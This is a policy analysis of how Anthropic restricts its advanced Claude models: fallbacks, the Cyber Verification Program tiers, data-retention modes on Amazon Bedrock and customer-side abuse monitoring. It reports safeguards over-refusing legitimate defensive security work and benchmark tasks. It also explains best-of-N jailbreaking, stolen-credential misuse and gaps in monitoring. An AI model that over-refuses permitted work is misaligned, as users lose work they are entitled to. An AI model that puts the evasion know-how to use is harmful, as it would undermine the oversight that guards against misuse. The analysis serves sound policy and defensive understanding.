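Both percentages describe the same day. If each of the four coding sessions had contained just one flagged call, the share of sessions flagged would still be 4%, but the share of calls flagged would fall to 0.4%. The FrontierBench figures suggest that flagged calls cluster in long tasks. Flagged calls made up 42% of all calls and occurred in only 26% of the trials, so those trials must have averaged at least twice as many calls as the rest.

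The two figures also cover different kinds of work. Anthropic's average includes everyone who uses Fable, even people drafting letters, while FrontierBench consists of difficult technical tasks. A company can't predict its own refusal rate from either figure and would do better to measure it in its own traffic.

The 5% average is almost irrelevant to some customers. *Claude Fable 5*, by the security-testing firm CovertSwarm, points out that an office worker would barely notice the 5%, but for a security team it "is the job". The fallbacks also made Fable hard to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, it fell back every time.

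Mowshowitz defends the arrangement by arguing that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, so the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This holds for most customers. Even CovertSwarm's staff still have Opus for security work and gain a better model for everything else. The argument is weaker as a defense of the API's default, under which a developer who hasn't set up fallback gets no answer.

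It also doesn't show that Fable had to block so much. In July, Anthropic released Opus 5 with a narrower rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. So the insurer's engineer could now get an answer from Opus 5 itself. Opus 5 also blocks purely defensive work less often than Fable 5 does, while blocking nearly as many harmful requests.

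Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that Opus 5's classifiers would step in around 85% less often than Fable 5's. The FrontierBench results are consistent with this, since the classifiers stepped in on 4% of trials for Opus 5 and 26% for Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 43.3% and Fable 5 scored 33.7%, with Opus 5 at half the price. When the safeguards stopped either model, Opus 4.8 answered instead, so Fable 5's score partly reflects the performance of Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% by itself.

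The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* says that Fable's frequent interventions had drawn heavy criticism, which may have influenced the new rule. Anthropic could also be less strict with Opus 5 because a mistake by its classifiers would do less harm. Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, succeeding in 131 of the 250 Firefox attempts. Anthropic was more cautious with the next Fable model, 5.1. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

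### Results without the model

In August, Anthropic found a way to give many more customers some of Mythos's abilities without approving each one. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) attributes the greatest danger to direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model toward an attack. Someone who receives only a finished product, such as a patch, has much less opportunity to do that.

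Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, started running on Mythos 5 on August 21. If the insurer has a Claude Enterprise plan, its administrator can turn the tool on, and the engineer can then use it to scan the attachment program's code. Mythos returns a list of flaws, each with its type, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The engineer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. The engineer works on fixes in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which uses whichever models the insurer already has, and a person must approve every patch.

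So the insurer can have Mythos check the code that Fable would have handed to Opus 4.8, without joining Project Glasswing. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products in the same way. A hospital might then receive an alert or a patch from a tool it already uses, but it could not prompt the model itself.

This is a good example of Shevlane's structured access. The gate is on the output, so Anthropic doesn't have to judge the motives of thousands of customers. An ordinary permission is enough to control which of the insurer's staff can run a scan.

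Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code the customer owns, but it doesn't explain in the announcement how it checks this, and anyone can copy an open-source project. But a dishonest customer would still have to use another model to write the exploit, and Mythos has its largest lead in exploit writing.

The approach also works only for tasks whose output can be predicted. A penetration tester, who simulates an attack to see how far an intruder could get, must choose each step based on the result of the last, and so can't work from a finished list. Penetration testers still need direct access to a model with fewer safeguards, and somebody has to decide which of them to trust.

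### Choosing winners

The most serious complaint about Project Glasswing is that it gave Anthropic too much power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. According to Axios, success in security used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. It adds that selective access lets the AI laboratories make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

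Anthropic had good reasons to give only a few users access at first. In April it lacked the safeguards to make a public release safe. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare. And it believed that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slowest part of the work, rather than finding them. Sending maintainers thousands more reports from hundreds of new users could have added to the backlog.

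These reasons justify giving early access to a water company or the maintainers of a widely used program, whose repairs benefit everyone who depends on them. They are less convincing for companies that sell security. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview from the first day, while a smaller competitor had to wait and could not apply. If Anthropic judges candidates by how many people an attack would affect, it will tend to favor the largest vendors, because they have the most customers. Anthropic also sells its own security product, so it has a commercial interest in some of these decisions even if it makes them fairly.

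The advantage seems to have been real but fairly short. By July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 at attacking small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in. Anthropic sold Opus 5 to everyone, though with safeguards. After that, a place on the list was useful mostly because it gave access without those safeguards and because Mythos was skilled at writing exploits. Putting Mythos inside other companies' tools could spread its benefits more widely, although the vendors Anthropic works with first will have another head start. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for open-source security, which could help projects that lack the resources to secure their software.

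On balance, the case for a small first group is strong, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic took applications only from open-source maintainers. A form with published criteria would have let a small security company or a little-known supplier of hospital software apply too, and Anthropic could still have accepted only 50 organizations. Reviewing the applications would have taken staff time, but Anthropic was already dealing with the lobbying.

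### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since replaced Glasswing's invitations with an application process. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again describes two forms of one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organizations that want Mythos 5.2 can apply for approval through the Cyber Verification Program or its equivalent for the life sciences.

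Customers approved for Claude Mythos 5.2 pay the same price as those using Claude Fable 5.2. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, lists it as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a fifth less than in June. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, so Enterprise customers can still get Claude Security's scans without applying for access to the model.

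Many researchers would gain little from applying for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two versions on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well models do scientific work as agents. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

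## Data retention as a condition of access on Amazon Bedrock

Customers must accept Claude Fable's 30-day data retention rule even if they never trigger its safeguards. Earlier Claude models didn't have this rule. It applies to every "Covered Model", which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as a Claude model whose abilities substantially exceed those of earlier models and create more risk if misused. Anthropic classified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Covered Models when it released them on June 9, 2026, and later added versions 5.1 and 5.2.

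To justify keeping records, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the filters. If a filter misses one variation in 500, and the misses are independent, an attacker who sends 500 will probably succeed:

```
Chance that all 500 fail         = (499/500)^500 = 37%
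Chance that at least one works   = 100% - 37%    = 63%
```

A provider doesn't necessarily need the text of prompts to notice repeated abuse, because it could count how often it has blocked an account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* as of April 2026, AWS already used its classifiers' results to look for repeated abuse on Bedrock without storing prompts. Anthropic's case for retaining data is stronger for campaigns whose requests look harmless individually, such as state espionage or stealing data for ransom.

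Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also raises the problem of stolen credentials. If a thief used the insurer's key to probe other companies' networks, each request might look like ordinary security work. A provider that could compare the requests with a month of the insurer's claims letters would have a much better chance of noticing the misuse.

On its own API, Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Its staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

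### Why Bedrock customers objected

In April, AWS told Bedrock customers that no human reviewed their prompts or outputs, and that it didn't store them or share them with the models' developers. But AWS's terms of June 1 let Bedrock store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Developers such as Anthropic still didn't see the data. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, this separation got Bedrock through companies' procurement and legal reviews.

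The claims letters contain medical details, so sharing them with Anthropic would involve the insurer's lawyers. Anthropic would become a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data on behalf of one of the insurer's suppliers. The insurer might have to amend its data-processing agreements, update its published list of sub-processors and check its legal basis for each use of the model.

InfoQ quotes a Reddit user whose company handles health data. The company had the contract required by US health law in place with AWS, but not with Anthropic. A German user called the data retention requirement a "deal breaker". Anonymous comments can't show how many companies had similar concerns, but Anthropic later acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

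### How Bedrock decides whether a call can go ahead

AWS turned Anthropic's condition into a setting called the data retention mode. As of November, AWS's *Data retention* lists four modes, from least to most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS stores nothing |
| default | AWS follows the model's own policy and may store data to detect abuse |
| aws_review | AWS may also have its staff review the data |
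| provider_data_share | AWS may also share the data with the model's developer, although it no longer does so |

Each mode includes the permissions of the modes above it in the table. For each model, AWS publishes a list of allowed modes, which contains the minimum mode the model requires and every more permissive mode. Claude Fable 5 allows only aws_review and provider_data_share, while Claude Opus 4.8 allows all four modes.

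A customer can set a mode for an account and for each project within it. The value "inherit" expresses no preference, so AWS looks for the first value that does:

```
Effective mode = first value other than "inherit" from:
                 project, then account, then model default

The call can go ahead if the effective mode
is one of the model's allowed modes.
```

Three combinations at the insurer would come out like this:

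| Project | Account | Effective mode | Call to Fable 5 | Call to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inherit | inherit | Model default | Refused | Goes ahead; nothing stored |
| aws_review | none | aws_review | Goes ahead; AWS stores it for up to 30 days | Goes ahead; nothing stored |
| none | aws_review | none | Refused | Goes ahead; nothing stored |

In the top row, nobody has configured anything, and Fable 5 doesn't work because AWS requires customers to explicitly choose aws_review or the more permissive mode. With Fable, somebody again had to switch the model on, eight months after AWS removed model activation.

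The other two rows show that a project's setting overrides its account's, whether the project's setting is more or less permissive. They also show that AWS doesn't store every request under a permissive setting. Opus 4.8 allows "none", so AWS doesn't keep requests to it even in a project set to aws_review.

Projects exist only on bedrock-mantle, so requests through the other endpoint, bedrock-runtime, follow the account's setting. To accept retention for just one team on bedrock-runtime, the insurer has to give that team its own account or use ordinary permissions to control who can call Fable. When the current mode makes a model unavailable, a developer can see this by looking up the model on bedrock-mantle. On bedrock-runtime, the call fails with a validation error, and there is no equivalent way to look up which modes a model allows.

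The account setting applies to one region at a time. If AWS sends a request to another region to find capacity, it stores the data in that region. This matters to a European company that must keep personal data in Europe. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, AWS announced it on Bedrock with US and global inference profiles but none limited to Europe.

### Locking the setting with an SCP

An administrator at the insurer may not want developers to accept 30-day retention on the company's behalf. AWS therefore lets an SCP test which mode someone is trying to set, using a condition key called DataRetentionMode. AWS's sample policy, simplified and applied to all the insurer's accounts except one for research, looks like this:

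```
SCP on every account except research
  Allow   everything
  Deny    setting any retention mode except none
          (for accounts and projects, on both endpoints)
```

Developers in the research account can still choose aws_review and use Fable. In every other account, AWS refuses the change, no matter how broad the developer's permissions are. A second sample policy blocks only aws_review and provider_data_share, for companies that can accept automated storage but can't let outsiders read their content.

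The SCP controls changes to the retention setting but doesn't alter its current value, so AWS's statement that the stricter policy ensures it never retains any data from the organization's requests is true only if the accounts are already set to "none". An account left on "inherit" uses each model's default. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps for up to 30 days the requests that its classifiers flag, according to the November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. An account already set to provider_data_share would also stay that way. InfoQ recommended the SCP to teams that wanted to restore zero retention after enabling sharing, but those teams would also have needed to change the setting back. The insurer should set "none" in every region it uses, then apply the SCP.

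The insurer's administrators can use the tools they use for databases and storage to refuse data retention or accept it for certain accounts, but they can't use IAM to change Anthropic's requirement. To use Fable, a developer needs both permission to call it and an account or project whose retention mode meets that requirement.

A customer that needs Fable without retention has to request an exemption. AWS and the model's developer review each request for a specific account and model. If they approve it, AWS adds "none" to the model's allowed modes for that account. The customer cannot create this entitlement through its own policies.

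The scope of the retention setting differs on other platforms. On Anthropic's own API, a company with zero data retention (ZDR) can turn on retention for one workspace and leave it off for the rest. On Microsoft's cloud, the company needs a separate Azure subscription for the Covered Models.

### The June launch

AWS's review mode did not exist when Fable 5 launched on June 9. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed provider_data_share as the only mode allowed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To use either model, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which required human review and 30 days' retention. AWS's launch post said that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary." The same day, AWS added a clause to its service terms under which customers instructed it to transfer their content to Anthropic.

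The next day, Securosis (2026), a security research firm, published a detailed criticism by the cloud security researcher Chris Farris. Farris objected mainly to how AWS had introduced the requirement, but accepted that it came from Anthropic and that customers are responsible for their own settings.

AWS released the setting and the models together without warning security teams, so a developer could agree to share data before the security team knew this was possible. Securosis argued that AWS could have released the setting and the controls earlier. This seems right, because companies could then have locked their accounts before the models were available.

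A single command could also change the setting for a whole account, and Securosis warned that anyone with a suitable key could run it. The risk was real but limited, because the person needed permission to change the setting and the change affected only requests to models that required sharing. A customer could limit sharing to one project, but AWS's launch post gave commands only for the account-wide change.

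The console had no page for the setting, so administrators who check settings there could easily miss it. Monitoring tools could also miss changes to it, because AWS's audit log records changes made through bedrock-mantle under a different source name from other Bedrock events. Securosis found that AWS's list of logged events left out the account-wide change.

According to Securosis, AWS had not published guidance on using an SCP to block the change when it announced the models, and later added the guidance to its documentation without an announcement. An early version of AWS's launch post explained how to turn sharing on but didn't mention the SCP that could prevent it, and one sentence got the mode's name wrong.

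AWS's June documentation also made the SCP risky to use, because it listed only "default" and provider_data_share as allowed modes for Opus 4.8. If the list was correct, a company that set its accounts to "none", as the SCP required, would have lost Opus 4.8 as well as Fable. The list may have been a mistake, because AWS promised on the same page that nothing would change for older models, but an administrator would have had to test the setting to find out.

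It wasn't clear where the data went. AWS said the data left its boundary, while Anthropic said data retained from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's systems and reviewers read the data where AWS stored it, but even then a customer could no longer say that its model supplier never saw its data.

AWS later advised customers to put Fable in its own Bedrock project and keep other work under zero retention. But on June 12 it withdrew both models to comply with a US export directive, so the first customers had used them for only three days.

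### From sharing to review inside AWS

AWS stopped requiring customers to share data with Anthropic on September 1, 2026, as far as the public record shows. On July 5, after Fable returned, Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reported that calls still required `provider_data_share`. AWS's August 20 terms still contained the clause about transferring content to Anthropic, and ConductAtlas shows that AWS removed it in the September 1 version.

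On the same day, AWS launched Fable 5.1 with the new aws_review mode. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* describes a test on September 2, when AWS's command-line tool could already check and change the setting.

AWS doesn't explain the change in its announcement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes Anthropic's wider retreat to pushback from enterprises, which matches Anthropic's account of its talks with customers. Competition may also have contributed, since OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted that promise with Anthropic's policy.

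Anthropic kept the retention requirement for most customers, despite Willing's headline. On Bedrock, AWS still stores all Fable requests for up to 30 days and checks them automatically. According to its abuse-detection page, people may review only requests that the classifiers flag, but according to its data-retention page, AWS may review any request. The insurer no longer has to treat Anthropic as a sub-processor for this data, but Amazon employees might read a claims letter, a possibility AWS had ruled out in April.

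Customers who enabled provider_data_share in the summer don't need to do anything, because AWS now treats it the same as aws_review. Switching to aws_review would still be sensible, because AWS says only that it doesn't share content with developers "today", and keeping the old mode grants a permission the customer no longer needs.

AWS customers can also buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. A company that needs to keep its prompts away from Anthropic therefore has to check which of the two services its developers use.

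Keeping the data inside AWS probably makes monitoring less effective against campaigns spread across several platforms, like the distillation that Anthropic reported in February, because neither company can read all the requests. The companies could share warnings without sharing prompts, but AWS doesn't say in its documentation whether they do this for Fable.

### Monitoring data that the customer holds

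Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced on September 1 after working with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. With EFS, the insurer can keep its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the insurer, whose own staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't have to review anything.

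Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. Anthropic also refuses new batch jobs under EFS, so the insurer couldn't submit a night's claims letters as one batch. If the insurer uses its own encryption key, it also loses structured outputs on Covered Models.

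Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) started to reach customers in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Europa Press (2026) described the first deployments a day later in *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos*. Pogorelec (2026) called the release a public beta in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

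Bedrock seems to be behind on customer-owned storage and keys. AWS's abuse-detection page still describes them as plans, although the page may be out of date, since it doesn't mention Fable 5.2. AWS gives EFS-eligible customers full ZDR on Fable until December 31, 2026, and limited this to internal use when it announced the offer. If customer-owned storage isn't ready by then, these customers will have to accept 30-day retention in AWS or stop using Fable there.

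This interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument. If Anthropic can't detect serious misuse without stored records, it has given up that ability for some of its largest customers for several months. The risk is probably acceptable for a bank whose identity Anthropic knows and whose own staff use the model. But a bank's credentials are worth stealing, and Anthropic cited stolen credentials as one reason for keeping records.

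OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, is no longer just a preview. OpenAI now documents ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers, who must set up storage that they control and meet further technical requirements. The main difference from EFS is in who learns about a warning:

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
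| Where the content is | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the customer gets | The warning | The full warning |
| What the developer gets | Not stated in the announcement | Type of activity and severity |
| Status in early December 2026 | Public beta; still planned on Bedrock | Available to approved customers |

OpenAI can use its limited signal to decide whether to act against a customer. OpenAI says customers who want to appeal can choose to share the relevant prompts with it.

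However, OpenAI's commitment to ZDR has exceptions. The company reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after notifying them in writing. It can then store their content, encrypted, on its own systems, normally without human review. It can also keep flagged content and have staff read it to investigate or prevent severe risks. The contrast that Axios drew in August has therefore narrowed, since both companies offer some customers a way to hold their own data and can require retention from others.

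Sending warnings to the customer works well when an employee or a thief is misusing the account, because the customer wants to stop it and knows which behavior is normal, but not when the customer is the attacker. In that case, OpenAI would at least learn the type and severity of the activity. Unless Anthropic also receives some signal, a dishonest EFS customer might be the only one to learn that the monitoring had caught it. Anthropic therefore has good reason to limit EFS to customers it considers eligible, but then any company that wants Fable without giving up control of its data must again pass an approval gate.

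## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) is an approval gate for people whose security work Claude's safeguards would otherwise block. Approved customers get fewer refusals and, since October 2026, can use Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had reserved for its Glasswing partners. Applicants must show who they are, what security work they do and how they protect their own accounts. Anthropic's ordinary identity checks cover only the first of these.

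### From one form to three tiers

In 2025, before it had a program, Anthropic made exceptions by hand. It let some users call models without its output classifiers after examining whether their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and protected information well. In April 2026, alongside Opus 4.7 and its new cyber safeguards, Anthropic opened a public application form, *Cyber Use Case*, for anyone whose legitimate work the safeguards blocked. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) couldn't apply at first, but by July they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

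The original program was free, covered Opus and Sonnet models and had one level of access. Security researcher van de Meer (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that Anthropic divided risky security work into two categories. Work with almost no defensive purpose, such as developing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone. Approval lifted the default blocks on dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw during a test.

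*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from Anthropic sent in September, lists basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as examples of dual-use work. A red team imitates attackers to test an organization's defenses, and a bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. The approval covered only the uses the customer had described, and only in one Anthropic account.

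On October 6, Anthropic merged this program with Project Glasswing and divided the result into three tiers, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026). The program previously had a single level, so Anthropic had to offer much the same exemptions to a malware analyst and a penetration-testing firm. It can now approve the analyst quickly and spend more time vetting the firm.

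Glasswing's results are part of the case for admitting more defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 have so far received a critical or high severity rating. These counts don't show how many flaws the partners would have found with other tools, or how many they have fixed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged two days after the merger that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

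### What each tier allows

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
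| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plans | Any paid plan or the API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of the team's record or the firm's standing | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
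| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

All three tiers offer the same models, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but higher tiers have fewer safeguards. An open-source maintainer with a Pro subscription can now get approval to prompt Mythos directly, although Pro users pay for Mythos separately through usage credits.

Every tier prohibits some activities, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and anything with a stated malicious purpose. The September email also listed command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an intruder uses to direct machines it has taken over, but the current list does not. Red teams often set up such servers to imitate a real attack, so Anthropic may have decided to allow them at the Red Team tier, though it doesn't say so explicitly.

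Applicants for the Red Team tier must provide much more evidence of purpose than an ordinary identity check requires. A company applying for its own red team must show that it has a serious security program, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and provide evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

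These documents are good evidence that a team does this work and is competent at it. They can't show that a particular request concerns a system the team is allowed to attack, because a stranger's server looks much like the company's own in a prompt. Anthropic therefore still has to monitor approved customers, and it requires data retention unless they have an exemption. The filters for prohibited work also stay on, so LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) slightly overstates what these customers get when it describes specialists accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without filters.

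Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators. For current models, Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review.

In early October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven business days for every applicant. The current targets are shorter for Defense Access and longer for Red Team Access, where reviews are already taking more than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants for a higher tier get a lower one in the meantime if they qualify for it, so a red team can at least analyze malware while it waits. Anthropic does not publish actual waiting times.

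### From approval to access at a bank

Suppose a bank that uses Anthropic's API has 70 penetration testers, a security team of 150 and 3,000 ordinary developers. An administrator applies once for the whole organization. Anthropic approves the bank for Red Team and Defense Access and issues a grant for each.

The grants are entitlements, and nobody at the bank can use them until the administrator assigns them to workspaces. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes the procedure. The administrator creates a workspace for each team, adds its members and attaches the right grant. The bank can't attach either grant to its default workspace, so it has to choose who gets access. The developers stay in ordinary workspaces with no grant.

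Requests from the three groups should then come out roughly like this:

| Request | Developers, no grant | Security team, Defense | Testers, Red Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws in the bank's source code | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Analyze malware found on a laptop | May be blocked | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Break into the bank's mobile app in an authorized test | Blocked | Blocked | Goes ahead |
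| Attack the interbank transfer system in an authorized test | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked without Specialized Access |
| Destroy the data on the bank's servers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work.

The bank must also watch its seat count. Every administrator of the organization uses a seat, even one who never calls a model. If the bank has eight administrators, none of them testers, the sum is:

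```
Testers in the workspace         70
Organization administrators       8
Seats used                       78
Limit for Red Team Access        75
```

The bank is three seats over its limit, and Anthropic cuts off access for every workspace with the program until the bank is back within it. Hiring one tester too many could stop all 70 in the middle of a test. Refusing only the latest additions would enforce the same limit with less disruption.

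The bank can add staff up to the limit without applying again, but only members of the team named in its application can use the Red Team grant. Anthropic asks for identity details of the organization and the applicant. For everyone else, it relies on the bank's background checks and on the administrator to add the right people to the workspace.

On the Claude Enterprise plan, administrators assign a grant to a custom role instead of a workspace. Team plans don't let administrators limit a grant by role, so a company with Defense Access on a Team plan gives it to everyone, including the sales staff. Anthropic treats a company's Enterprise and API accounts as separate organizations, so a bank whose testers use both has to apply twice.

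If a developer uses the wrong workspace, the API returns a 404 error, as if the model didn't exist, so the developer may not realize that permission is the problem. PayPal's gateway hides restricted models the same way.

### Why a stolen key would undo the vetting

If one of the bank's testers leaves a permanent API key in a script and publishes the script by mistake, anyone who finds the key can call Mythos with the safeguards that Anthropic reduced for the bank. The information the bank submitted about itself is still true, but it doesn't describe the person using the leaked key.

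The theft would also be harder to notice than at the insurer, where exploits would stand out among the claims letters. A red team's account is supposed to produce exploits, so a thief's requests might look normal.

Anthropic therefore limits how long a stolen credential can work. If nobody notices the theft, and it is equally likely at any point in the credential's life, the thief has this much time:

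| Credential | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | No limit | No limit |
| Seven-day key | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| One-hour federated token | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

Anthropic is phasing out keys altogether, presumably because an AI agent can attempt many attacks in three and a half days. Programs can use workload identity federation instead, and Anthropic offers developers a login command for interactive work.

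Customers' conditions depend on the tier:

| Condition | Defense, until December 14, 2026 | Defense, from December 15 | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Any kind | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys in Anthropic's Console | Must expire within seven days | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Devices | No listed condition | No listed condition | Controlled by the organization | Also managed, with malware protection |
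| Background checks and outbound network controls | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |

Multi-factor login requires more than one proof of identity, such as a password and a code. A fake login page can trick someone into typing both. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, prevent this by responding only to the genuine site. Outbound network controls limit where the company's machines can send traffic, which makes it harder for a misdirected agent to reach somebody else's systems.

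Anthropic can enforce the rule on API keys itself, because it issues them. A workspace that breaks the rule stays inactive, and the Console shows the administrator what to fix. For background checks and network controls, Anthropic asks the customer to attest that they are in place, so a careless company could pass without having them.

The rules for the higher tiers also appear to conflict. Applicants must attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console won't activate their workspaces until keys are turned off. Perhaps the first rule covers keys elsewhere in the organization. A team preparing to apply can satisfy both rules by using no keys.

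These conditions are much stricter than Anthropic's normal practice, since its ordinary API accepts keys that never expire. But a thief who takes over the program that requests tokens can keep requesting new ones, and a dishonest tester already has access.

### Differences between the clouds

A customer that uses Claude through a cloud provider must prove that it controls the cloud account. Otherwise a legitimate security firm could pass the checks and have its exemptions applied to somebody else's account. The customer links its account in Anthropic's Verification Portal, then creates a special role on AWS or runs a supplied command on Google Cloud. Only someone with sufficient permissions in the account can do this, so Anthropic's approval relies partly on the cloud's IAM system. A customer can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google projects.

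| Route | Tiers | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | All | Assign the grant to a workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS or Google Cloud | All | Link the account, then turn on the tier |
| Microsoft Foundry | All | Deploy a Claude model first, then link the subscription and turn on the tier |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | All | Link the project, turn on the tier, accept a safety addendum and share data with Anthropic |
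| Amazon Bedrock | All, for a few customers | Have an exemption from data retention |
| Other companies' platforms | Defense and Red Team | Get an enrollment link from the platform |

Google's data-sharing setting applies separately to each model and location. A bank that used two Claude models in two locations would have to set it four times in every project. The setting lets Google share the bank's data with Anthropic, so the bank's lawyers may object for the same reasons that Bedrock customers objected to Fable in June.

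On cloud platforms, access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval. A company with a committed Anthropic contract must also fill in a short form and accept a private offer in the cloud provider's marketplace.

Among Bedrock customers, Anthropic currently admits only those with an exemption from data retention. The program requires people to review requests that automated systems flag, and Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support this. AWS's documentation allows its staff to review flagged Fable requests, so what Bedrock lacks may be a way to connect those reviews to Anthropic's program.

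As a result, a security firm that is willing to let AWS store and review its requests can't join on Bedrock, but one that Anthropic has exempted from storage can. Anthropic has presumably vetted the exempt customers and trusts them, but they get both weaker safeguards and less monitoring. Customers in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which monitors data in the customer's own storage, will be able to apply once EFS is available on Bedrock.

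### Work for clients

Approval covers work on a customer's own code, products and systems, plus independent research such as bug bounties. A company that wants to use its access for clients needs another approval for each service or product.

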